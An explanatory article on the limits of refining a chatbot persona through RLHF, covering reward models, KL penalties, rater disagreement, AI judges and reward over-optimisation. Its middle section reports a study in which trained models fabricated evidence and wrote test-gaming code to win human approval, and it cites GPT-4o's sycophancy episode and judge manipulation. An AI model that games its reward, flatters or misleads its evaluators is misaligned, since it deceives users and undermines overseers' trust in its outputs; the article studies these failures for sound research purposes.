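# Can a chatbot's persona be perfected by repeated testing? The limits of optimising against human feedback

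## The testing loop and what "perfected" would require

A chatbot's persona is the stable manner, tone and character it shows across conversations, such as how warm or brisk it is and how readily it jokes, hedges or disagrees. Developers shape it largely by trial and selection. They have a language model write several replies to the same message, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to write more replies like the preferred ones. Then they test the new version, release it, gather users' reactions and repeat the process. The core of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first developed on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied to language models. Each round favours what people liked better, but whether enough rounds would produce an ideal conversational partner depends on what each stage measures and what it passes to the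 next.

Users can also change a chatbot's persona for one conversation by telling it to write as, say, a burnt-out employee. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a 2026 lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert says such prompting achieves a lot but is unstable. Training writes a base persona into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the persona underlies every conversation. Laboratories publish little about this work. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that, as of 2026, outside researchers do not know its core trade-offs or quite how to study it.

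### From text predictor to candidate replies

A chatbot starts as a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It can continue almost any text in almost any voice, and has no settled manner of its own. Developers first train it on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe that most later work builds on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers, then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. After the further steps described below, the model became InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

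Once a model has learned to answer prompts by imitating examples, developers train it on people's preferences, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write a good one. A language model assigns probabilities to possible replies, so developers can sample several different replies to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine replies at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Companies with a public product can also collect preferences from their users by showing two replies side by side or putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

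As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the reply that wins a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown. It may still be wrong or dull.

Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on the character of Anthropic's Claude, has described a variant in which researchers write out the traits they want, and the model generates test questions, answers them and ranks its own answers against the traits. Human feedback still comes from people who then closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour, and from users once the model is released.

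### From comparisons to a score

A model produces too many replies in training for people to judge each one, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number.

The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If reply A has score r(A) and reply B has score r(B), then

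P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores one point more than B, it equals 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 1/1.37 = 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

Training uses this formula to work back from people's choices to scores. For every recorded choice, the developers compute the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen reply, and they adjust the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point lower. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best reproduce the choices. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well this carried over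 to other people by training reward models on four groups of labelers and predicting the choices of a fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, against 72.4% for the labelers they had learned from. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert stresses in *Reward Modeling*, so adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, at the average score of their labelers' own written answers. The scale has no maximum, so one reply can score higher than another, but no score means that a reply is as good as it could be or that a persona is perfect.

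### From a score to a changed model

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n, which draws n replies, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. In a small example from Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*, four replies to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user sees the first. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. If developers then fine-tune the model on the selected replies, the method becomes rejection sampling, and the choice of replies begins to shape the persona. Lambert's example has five prompts with four replies each. Keeping the best reply to each prompt gives five training examples. Keeping the five highest-scoring replies overall also gives five, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best reply scored only 0.6.

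Reinforcement learning works on the weights directly. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Taken alone, that instruction would push the model towards anything that scores well, including text that no longer makes sense. So developers subtract a cost for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

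expected score − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The first term is the average score that the reward model gives the new model's replies, so it favours replies that score highly. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over replies from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply has become. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fast when the new model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever have written. A large weight λ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small λ lets it move further to reach a higher score. (Many papers write β for this weight, and some write β for its inverse.) According to Lambert's *Regularization*, most RLHF systems as of 2026 use some version of this KL penalty.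 It is meant to limit over-optimisation, the point at which a rising score stops meaning better replies.

The objective has an exact solution, given in Halpern, Micha and colleagues' survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Ideal training multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so that they total one. In a made-up example, a user mentions a bad day at work, and the reference model opens its reply sympathetically half the time and practically the other half. Raters prefer the sympathetic opening in 73% of comparisons, so it scores one point higher. With λ = 1, the trained model opens sympathetically 73% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With λ = 0.1, the lead counts tenfold and the model opens sympathetically 99.995% of the time, even though raters preferred the practical opening in 27% of comparisons. Halpern and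 colleagues conclude more generally that errors too small to notice in the reward model can grow large in the finished chatbot.

The same solution shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point, because training only reweights replies the reference model could already produce. A reply that the reference model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is high enough to offset its low starting probability.

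In production, the score combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, lists what its reward signals assess: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written guidelines, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Someone has to set those weights, as the comparisons alone do not determine them.

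### Tests, release and the next round

OpenAI says it then runs the trained candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company treats these evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. Staff who know the intended behaviour well also talk to the model, in what they call "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations can block a launch.

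The last step is an A/B test, in which the developer gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. If users are assigned at random, any difference in behaviour beyond sampling noise must come from the model. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. If a candidate does well, the developer releases it to everyone, but can still withdraw it. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

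Released models produce new conversations, which developers use in the next round. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, each time using replies from the current best model. New comparisons are important because models differ in how they phrase things, so judgements about one model's replies apply less well to another's. Lambert reports in *Training Overview* that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude were going through many rounds.

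### Better than the last version, or close to the best

Each round tests whether people prefer the new version of the persona to the old one. A persona is "perfected" only if it is the best one possible, and repeated wins over earlier versions don't show how close it is to that.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which documents successive versions of a chatbot built for social conversation, reports human comparisons against both the previous version and a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. New versions only narrowly beat their immediate predecessors, winning between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Against GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this narrowed the gap from about 0.52 points to about 0.15. That is solid progress over four rounds, but the seventh version still lost to GPT-4o more often than it won. GPT-4o is also not an ideal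 standard, since it was simply another company's product at the time.

A slowdown in improvement also does not show that a persona is close to the best possible one. Suppose successive versions gain 0.10 points, then 0.05, then 0.025, halving each time. The total gain approaches 0.20 points whether the best possible persona is 0.2 points above the starting version or 2 points above it. Progress may slow because little remains to improve, because the model no longer produces candidates different enough to include a better one, or because raters cannot tell the candidates apart.

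"Convergence" can mean two different things here. When engineers say that a training run has converged, they mean that the score it optimises has stopped rising. Convergence on an ideal partner would mean that the gap in quality between the released persona and the best one shrinks towards zero over successive rounds.

### Five conditions for convergence

For the loop to converge in this second sense, five conditions would all have to hold, because each stage works on the output of the one before.

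To perfect a persona by repeated testing, ratings must track what is wanted. This requirement is meaningful only if "what is wanted" is defined separately from "what gets high ratings", for example by a user's considered judgement or a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models ought to behave. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this difference in their own project. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers really cared about. Ratings need not be precise, since enough comparisons will average out random errors, but if raters are consistently biased, more comparisons only measure the bias more exactly.

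The learned score must stay accurate on the replies that optimisation produces. Halpern and colleagues identify three ways a reward model has to generalise: from the replies people judged to replies nobody has judged, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from a sample of raters to the whole public. Optimisation demands more of the first kind of generalisation, because training changes which replies the model writes. The score therefore has to be accurate on the replies it ranks highest, not just on average across earlier replies, because training makes the highest-ranked replies more common.

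The tests must also stay informative. A better result must still indicate a better persona, even among versions that developers selected for doing well on the same test, and the test must be able to detect the differences that remain. A win rate of 52.5% is two standard errors above 50% after 1,600 independent comparisons, but a win rate of 50.2% needs 250,000 to reach the same threshold. The necessary sample grows with the inverse square of the gap between the win rate and 50%.

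Perfecting a persona requires users to agree on one target. The usual reward model gives each reply a single score for all users. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their differing judgements are noisy readings of a common truth. On that assumption, a 73% preference for sympathy means that sympathy is better and that the other 27% of judgements were mistakes. But if those judgements came from people who wanted practical advice, no single persona is best for everyone, and the testing loop has no single point to converge on.

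Finally, the target must stay the same long enough for the loop to reach it. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and a manner that suits debugging code may not suit advice about a divorce. A loop that runs faster than tastes and uses change could still follow them with a steady lag. The lag would disappear only if those changes died down, including any that the chatbot itself causes in the people who rate it.

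## What a human rating captures and what it misses

Every later stage of the loop learns from the ratings. A pairwise rating records that one person, on one occasion, picked one reply over another. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to which reply was preferred before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Raters usually judge only the latest reply in a conversation, although a persona becomes apparent over many replies, and they judge it before anyone has acted on its advice.

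Raters' choices contain two kinds of error. Random errors don't favour any sort of reply. For example, a rater may misread a line, or have no real preference and pick one anyway. Systematic errors push judgements in the same direction each time, as when raters tend to prefer the longer reply whatever it contains.

### How often raters disagree

People often contradict their own earlier ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same reply 68% of the time. This was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With only ten people these are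 rough estimates, but they suggest that chance has a substantial effect on a single rating. Suppose that each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability p. Two reports then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this simple model, which ignores ties, one rating in five is the opposite of the rater's settled preference.

People also disagree with one another, especially when the replies are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate-level evaluators to compare answers to 50 questions. Two people judged each pair of answers, seeing them in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted 14.5% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 33.2% of the time when all six answers came from one capable model. The higher figure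 is more relevant to training a persona, because developers usually compare replies from the same model. Some of this disagreement may be due to the order in which the evaluators saw the answers.

Other studies have found both more and less agreement. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of replies for dementia caregiving, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. When two people compared research proposals in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one saw a tie and the other saw a winner. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave 300 responses scores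 that correlated at 0.967 on average. Agreement evidently depends on the task, and rating a chatbot's manner is probably more like rating the dementia-care replies than like the task on which nine annotators' scores correlated almost perfectly.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

If errors are random, developers can overcome them with more ratings. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with practising lawyers. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers had a model write drafts at three intended levels of quality, and the lawyers compared them in pairs. The lawyers preferred the draft intended to be better in only 66.9% of individual comparisons. But rankings that combined all the comparisons for a task, about 51 of them, correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

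Random errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but they increase the number of comparisons needed. If one rating in five is reversed, a persona that 52.5% of people really prefer will win only 51.5% of comparisons (0.8 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 47.5). Detecting that lead at two standard errors takes about 4,400 comparisons, against 1,600 without the noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discards the slight preferences and trains only on the clear ones. That makes sense for a small dataset, but late in a persona's development the differences between versions are mostly slight.

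Collecting more ratings does not remove systematic error. Suppose two replies are equally good, but people pick the longer one 55% of the time because it looks more thorough. After 100 comparisons, the developers might attribute the result to chance. After 10,000, they can be nearly certain that the longer reply is "better", and a reward model trained on these choices will score it 0.20 points higher.

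### What raters favour

The largest recent measurement uses votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes across 116 models. It estimated how much differences in presentation changed an answer's odds of winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers and for the other measured features. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature, and the win rate it would produce between two otherwise evenly matched answers.

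| Feature of the answer | Change in odds of winning | Win rate from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

These effects are small, but so were the gains in *CharacterFlywheel*, where new versions of the chatbot won at most 52.5% of comparisons with their predecessors. If the chatbot's raters resembled the French voters, a moderate increase in bold text could have produced a win that large.

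It is hard to say how much of this preference is a mistake. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can help a reader find the main point. These features also tend to occur together, and the votes are observational, so Zilinskas and colleagues do not claim that bold text causes wins. When they adjusted the site's ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but the new ranking did not match outside tests of ability any better. The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in votes cast after several turns of conversation. This is consistent with formatting mattering most to people who vote quickly, but it may instead reflect which users choose to continue and what they are discussing.

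*compar:IA* (2026), an earlier paper about the site, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and suggests that faster answers may seem more reliable. Lambert suspects the opposite for models that reason before answering, since users may think less of one that replies too fast. Both claims about speed are conjectures, but they suggest that a rating can depend on more than the text.

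Errors in human ratings are easier to identify in medical advice, because researchers can check answers against clinical criteria. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones and tended to score worse on the criteria most important to patient safety. This held for both short and long case descriptions.

The effect of a confident tone on ratings is harder to measure, because confidence is a fault only when it is unwarranted. Researchers need questions whose answers they know but the raters do not.

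### The 2024 experiment on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval would make a model more accurate or merely more convincing. They cited earlier findings that people approve flawed replies that are assertive, long or flattering.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code, which counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. They trained the reading model once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site much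 like Compar:IA. They had too few human judgements of code to train a reward model for programming. People had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after this training. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

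| Setup | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setup, while correctness hardly changed. After training, the reading model made up more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' simple tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

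Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, on the trained models' answers, and between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes on those answers. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less.

Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), inspected the code and found that the training program had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When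 Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran the setup based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, gave both the model and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling as the reward rose, as it had in the original setup. So the original result also depended on something other than the missing text, perhaps the older model. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the full story too, but the original paper does not mention this.

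The criticism leaves the evidence about raters largely intact. The evaluators had the passage and an incentive to get the answer right, yet they accepted 41% to 47% of the reading model's wrong answers before any training on approval. When people judge a fluent argument under a time limit, their ratings measure persuasiveness as well as truth. It is less certain how much ordinary training worsens the problem. In the rerun, correct answers tended to earn high scores, and the model learned to give them more often. Training a persona can't rely on correctness in this way, because there is no answer key for how warm or frank a reply should be.

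### The rater's momentary state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that ratings may depend on the rater's condition as well as on properties of the reply, such as length and formatting. Journalists and researchers have documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who read violent and abusive material for long hours with little support. Some people who compare chatbot replies may do similar work or see similar material in users' messages. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under strain may come to prefer replies that acknowledge and validate feelings first and leave practical advice until later. A chatbot trained on their choices would then respond that way to anyone in distress.

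None of this has direct support yet. Evidence of strain comes mostly from moderation rather than preference rating, and nobody has shown that strain changes which replies raters choose. The paper's numbers are illustrative. In one example, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. This moves the overall preference for that reply from 50% to 53%, and the reward model scores it 0.12 points higher. With a weak KL penalty (λ = 0.1), that difference would be enough to turn an even split in the model's replies into roughly 77 to 23.

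Developers often check their data by measuring how well raters agree, but this would miss a shared leaning of this kind, because raters who lean the same way agree well. Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at just 0.1, their ratings are about as precise as those of 48 independent raters, by the standard formula for clustered samples (1,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.1). Nobody has measured this correlation for chatbot raters.

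Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could prove them wrong. The most direct is that the more distressing material a rater has read, the more that rater should prefer validating replies. Only companies with individual raters' records can test this. Outsiders could start with the proposed pilot study, which would collect replies to 200 prompts from three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. The pilot would establish whether text measures can reliably detect the predicted manner, but it could not show that raters' strain had caused it.

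### How written standards become training signals

An obvious alternative to relying on people's reactions is to write down what a good reply looks like and train the model towards that. A written standard applies to every reply, and the public can read it and argue about it. But training requires scores or choices between replies, so someone or something still has to judge each reply against the standard.

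Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, uses a written list of principles to train a model. A model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten replies. Then a model compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human choices in training the reward model, and the rest of the loop stays the same. A company can take the principles from its model specification, or have an AI grader score each reply against the specification.

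A rubric breaks the standard into separate criteria and assigns points to each. For example, a rubric for replying to a user whose dog has died might give two points for acknowledging the loss early, give one for leaving out unrequested advice, and deduct three for claiming to have owned a dog. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f records how well the reply meets a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight in points. A kind reply and a stilted one that meet the same criteria earn the same reward, because no criterion covers the difference between them.

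In Amanda Askell's version of character training, the model ranks its own answers against a list of traits, and those rankings serve as the preference data.

### The errors that written standards inherit

All these methods depend on an AI judge, and judges make random errors too. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models by showing them the same pair of answers in both orders. When one model had written all the answers, the steadiest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 44%. The 33% for people is not directly comparable, because the human test also changed the evaluator. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts on the significance and clarity of research ideas stayed the same only 72% to 76% of the time when the order was reversed.

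Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%. They infer that without a rubric, a judge changes its criteria from one pair to the next. But a judge that consistently applies an incomplete rubric will repeat the same mistake, so using a fixed rubric can turn some of the random error into systematic error.

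AI judges also have biases. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs of spoken replies that had received equal ratings, and every model tended to choose the longer one. This hardly affected the ranking of whole chatbots, because such pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular chatbot. It matters more in training, which often depends on choosing between replies of nearly equal quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the AI judges liked personalised replies far more than users did. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised reply 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%. When the researchers told the chatbot to personalise wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A persona trained on the AI judges' verdicts would therefore personalise its replies more than users wanted.

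Judges can agree and still be wrong. The two AI judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82% of the time, while two people did so 44% of the time. The AI judges in *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that high agreement may only mean that judges respond to the same surface features. If two judges learned from similar data, the second adds little independent evidence.

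*JudgmentBench* also directly compares ratings with rubrics. The lawyers scored the same drafts against detailed criteria written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. The rankings from these scores correlated with the intended order at only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for plain choices between drafts, although scoring took more than twice as long. AI graders showed the same pattern. Better drafts also tended to be longer, so a preference for longer drafts may explain part of the advantage of plain choices. Still, the result suggests that experts recognise good work more reliably than they can itemise it, and the same is likely true of wit or tact. Rubrics may do better where the requirements are easier to list. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences.

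The most successful rubric here was derived from people's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave a language model examples of which replies users had preferred, asked it to propose criteria that explained the choices, and then fitted the criteria's weights to users' choices. One run produced 12 criteria, including whether a reply made unwarranted assumptions about the user. On clear preferences from people it had not seen, the method predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the criteria. That is close to the 74% of strong preferences that participants themselves repeated three days later. Developers can see what the reward depends on and could delete a criterion such as length. But if nobody notices that a criterion reflects a bias, the fitted weights will preserve that bias.

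Developers often use people's choices again when checking a trained model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on written specifications, then compared it with the untrained version on 150 prompts. The comparison used four AI judges and three non-expert human annotators, who chose between anonymous replies. Such a check can catch a specification that produces bad replies, but it cannot reliably tell an improvement from a change that only pleases raters.

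Character training concentrates the risk in one model, which writes the questions, answers them and marks the answers. Any situation its questions leave out will be missing from the training data, and if it marks effusive answers as warm, training will reward effusiveness. A model used as a judge can also pass its style on to a different model. GPT-4o wrote some of Tulu 3's example answers and rated the comparisons used to train it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want to find out whether Tulu 3 picked up any of GPT-4o's emotional style. The researchers who check the results of character training know what they meant by each trait, unlike ordinary raters, but they still have to read the replies and decide whether they like them.

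## Why stronger selection pays less and can then do harm

A reward model learns raters' errors along with their good judgement. How much those errors affect the finished persona depends on how strongly developers select for high scores. They can select more strongly by drawing more candidate replies, training for longer or lowering λ, the weight on the KL penalty.

### Selection by a perfect judge

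Suppose the judge makes no errors. A model writes several replies to a message, their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the judge picks the best. The best of 10 replies is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. The best of 100 is 2.51 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better. Going from 10 replies to 100 therefore adds 0.97, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73, even though it takes 900 extra replies rather than 90.

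The gains shrink because excellent replies are rare. About one reply in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, one in 741 more than three, and one in 31,600 more than four. The size of a standard deviation depends on the model that writes the candidates. If its replies to a sad message are all alike, even a perfect judge can't pick one much better than the average.

Selection also moves the chatbot away from the reference model, and for best-of-n the KL divergence has an exact formula. Let u be the share of all possible replies that a given reply beats. Best-of-n makes that reply n·u^(n−1) times as probable as before, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning replies. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, so the total is

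KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 1.40 for 10 candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. Dividing each gain in quality by the square root of the divergence gives 1.30, 1.32 and 1.33, which is almost constant. So under a perfect judge the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and doubling the gain takes about four times the divergence. This is why researchers often measure how far a model has moved by d = √KL.

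### Selection by a judge that makes errors

Now suppose that the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error that varies just as much. Scores then have √2 times the spread of quality, so the highest-scoring of 100 replies has an average score of 3.55. Its true quality is on average only 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, because the other half of its score comes from random error.

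Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, and both are measured from their averages, a reply with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A judge whose errors vary as much as the quality of the replies picks the better of two random replies 75% of the time. That is slightly more often than the InstructGPT reward models matched their own labelers' choices, so such a judge is not unusually bad. But it needs 100 candidates to find a reply as good, on average, as a perfect judge would find among 16. Developers who measured progress by its scores would also think the replies had improved twice as much as they had.

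This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Lambert recounts how this idea later became the saying "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example above, the score becomes inflated but remains useful, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. If this kind of random error were the only problem, stronger selection would always help a little.

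Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) to explain how stronger selection can do harm. Optimisation can push replies outside the range that the reward model learned from. If longer replies were always better in the training data, the reward model may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. A feature may also accompany quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Finally, a capable chatbot may learn to manipulate the judge, though Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this.

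### Rare errors and errors on bad replies

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when error cancels the benefit of selection altogether. This depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, they become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. When the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the reply that received it is no better than average.

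As a made-up example, suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 replies exactly right. The remaining reply contains something, perhaps a stock phrase of comfort, that the judge overrates by a huge and unpredictable amount. Whenever the pool contains such replies, one of them wins. The table gives the winner's true quality, in standard deviations above the average reply. In the fourth column the overrated replies are of average quality, and in the last they are one standard deviation below average.

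| Candidates | Perfect judge | Error as variable as quality | Rare huge errors on average replies | Rare huge errors on poor replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

When choosing among up to 100 candidates, the judge with rare errors is clearly better than the one that is always a little wrong. With 1,000 candidates it is clearly worse, because there is a 63% chance that the pool contains an overrated reply. With 10,000 the chance is close to 100%, and the gain from selection has vanished or turned into a loss. Anyone who compared the two judges on ordinary pairs of replies would choose the wrong one for strong selection, because the judge with rare errors would be almost perfect on those pairs and the other would be right 75% of the time.

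A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as one likes. If the model gives replies that score above a very high threshold t with probability c/t, those replies raise the average score by about t × c/t = c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more probable those replies have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The resulting chatbot behaves almost exactly like the reference model, apart from an occasional reply with an extremely high score.

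If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory predicts that true quality will instead rise without limit as λ falls towards zero, provided that quality itself has no maximum. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. With the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing that a chatbot could exploit at a low KL divergence. A chatbot that produced the best text found 1% of the time would have raised its average score by 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove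 them.

The assumption that the judge's errors are independent of quality is the less plausible one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores very good and very bad replies exactly, but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on replies within one standard deviation of average. These errors average zero at every level of quality and are not heavy-tailed. Still, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling replies whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the gain in quality disappears as selection grows stronger. If the judge's largest errors fall on bad replies instead, selection makes the chatbot worse than it was before. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of link between error and quality probably explains why researchers have seen quality fall in experiments with light-tailed reward models.

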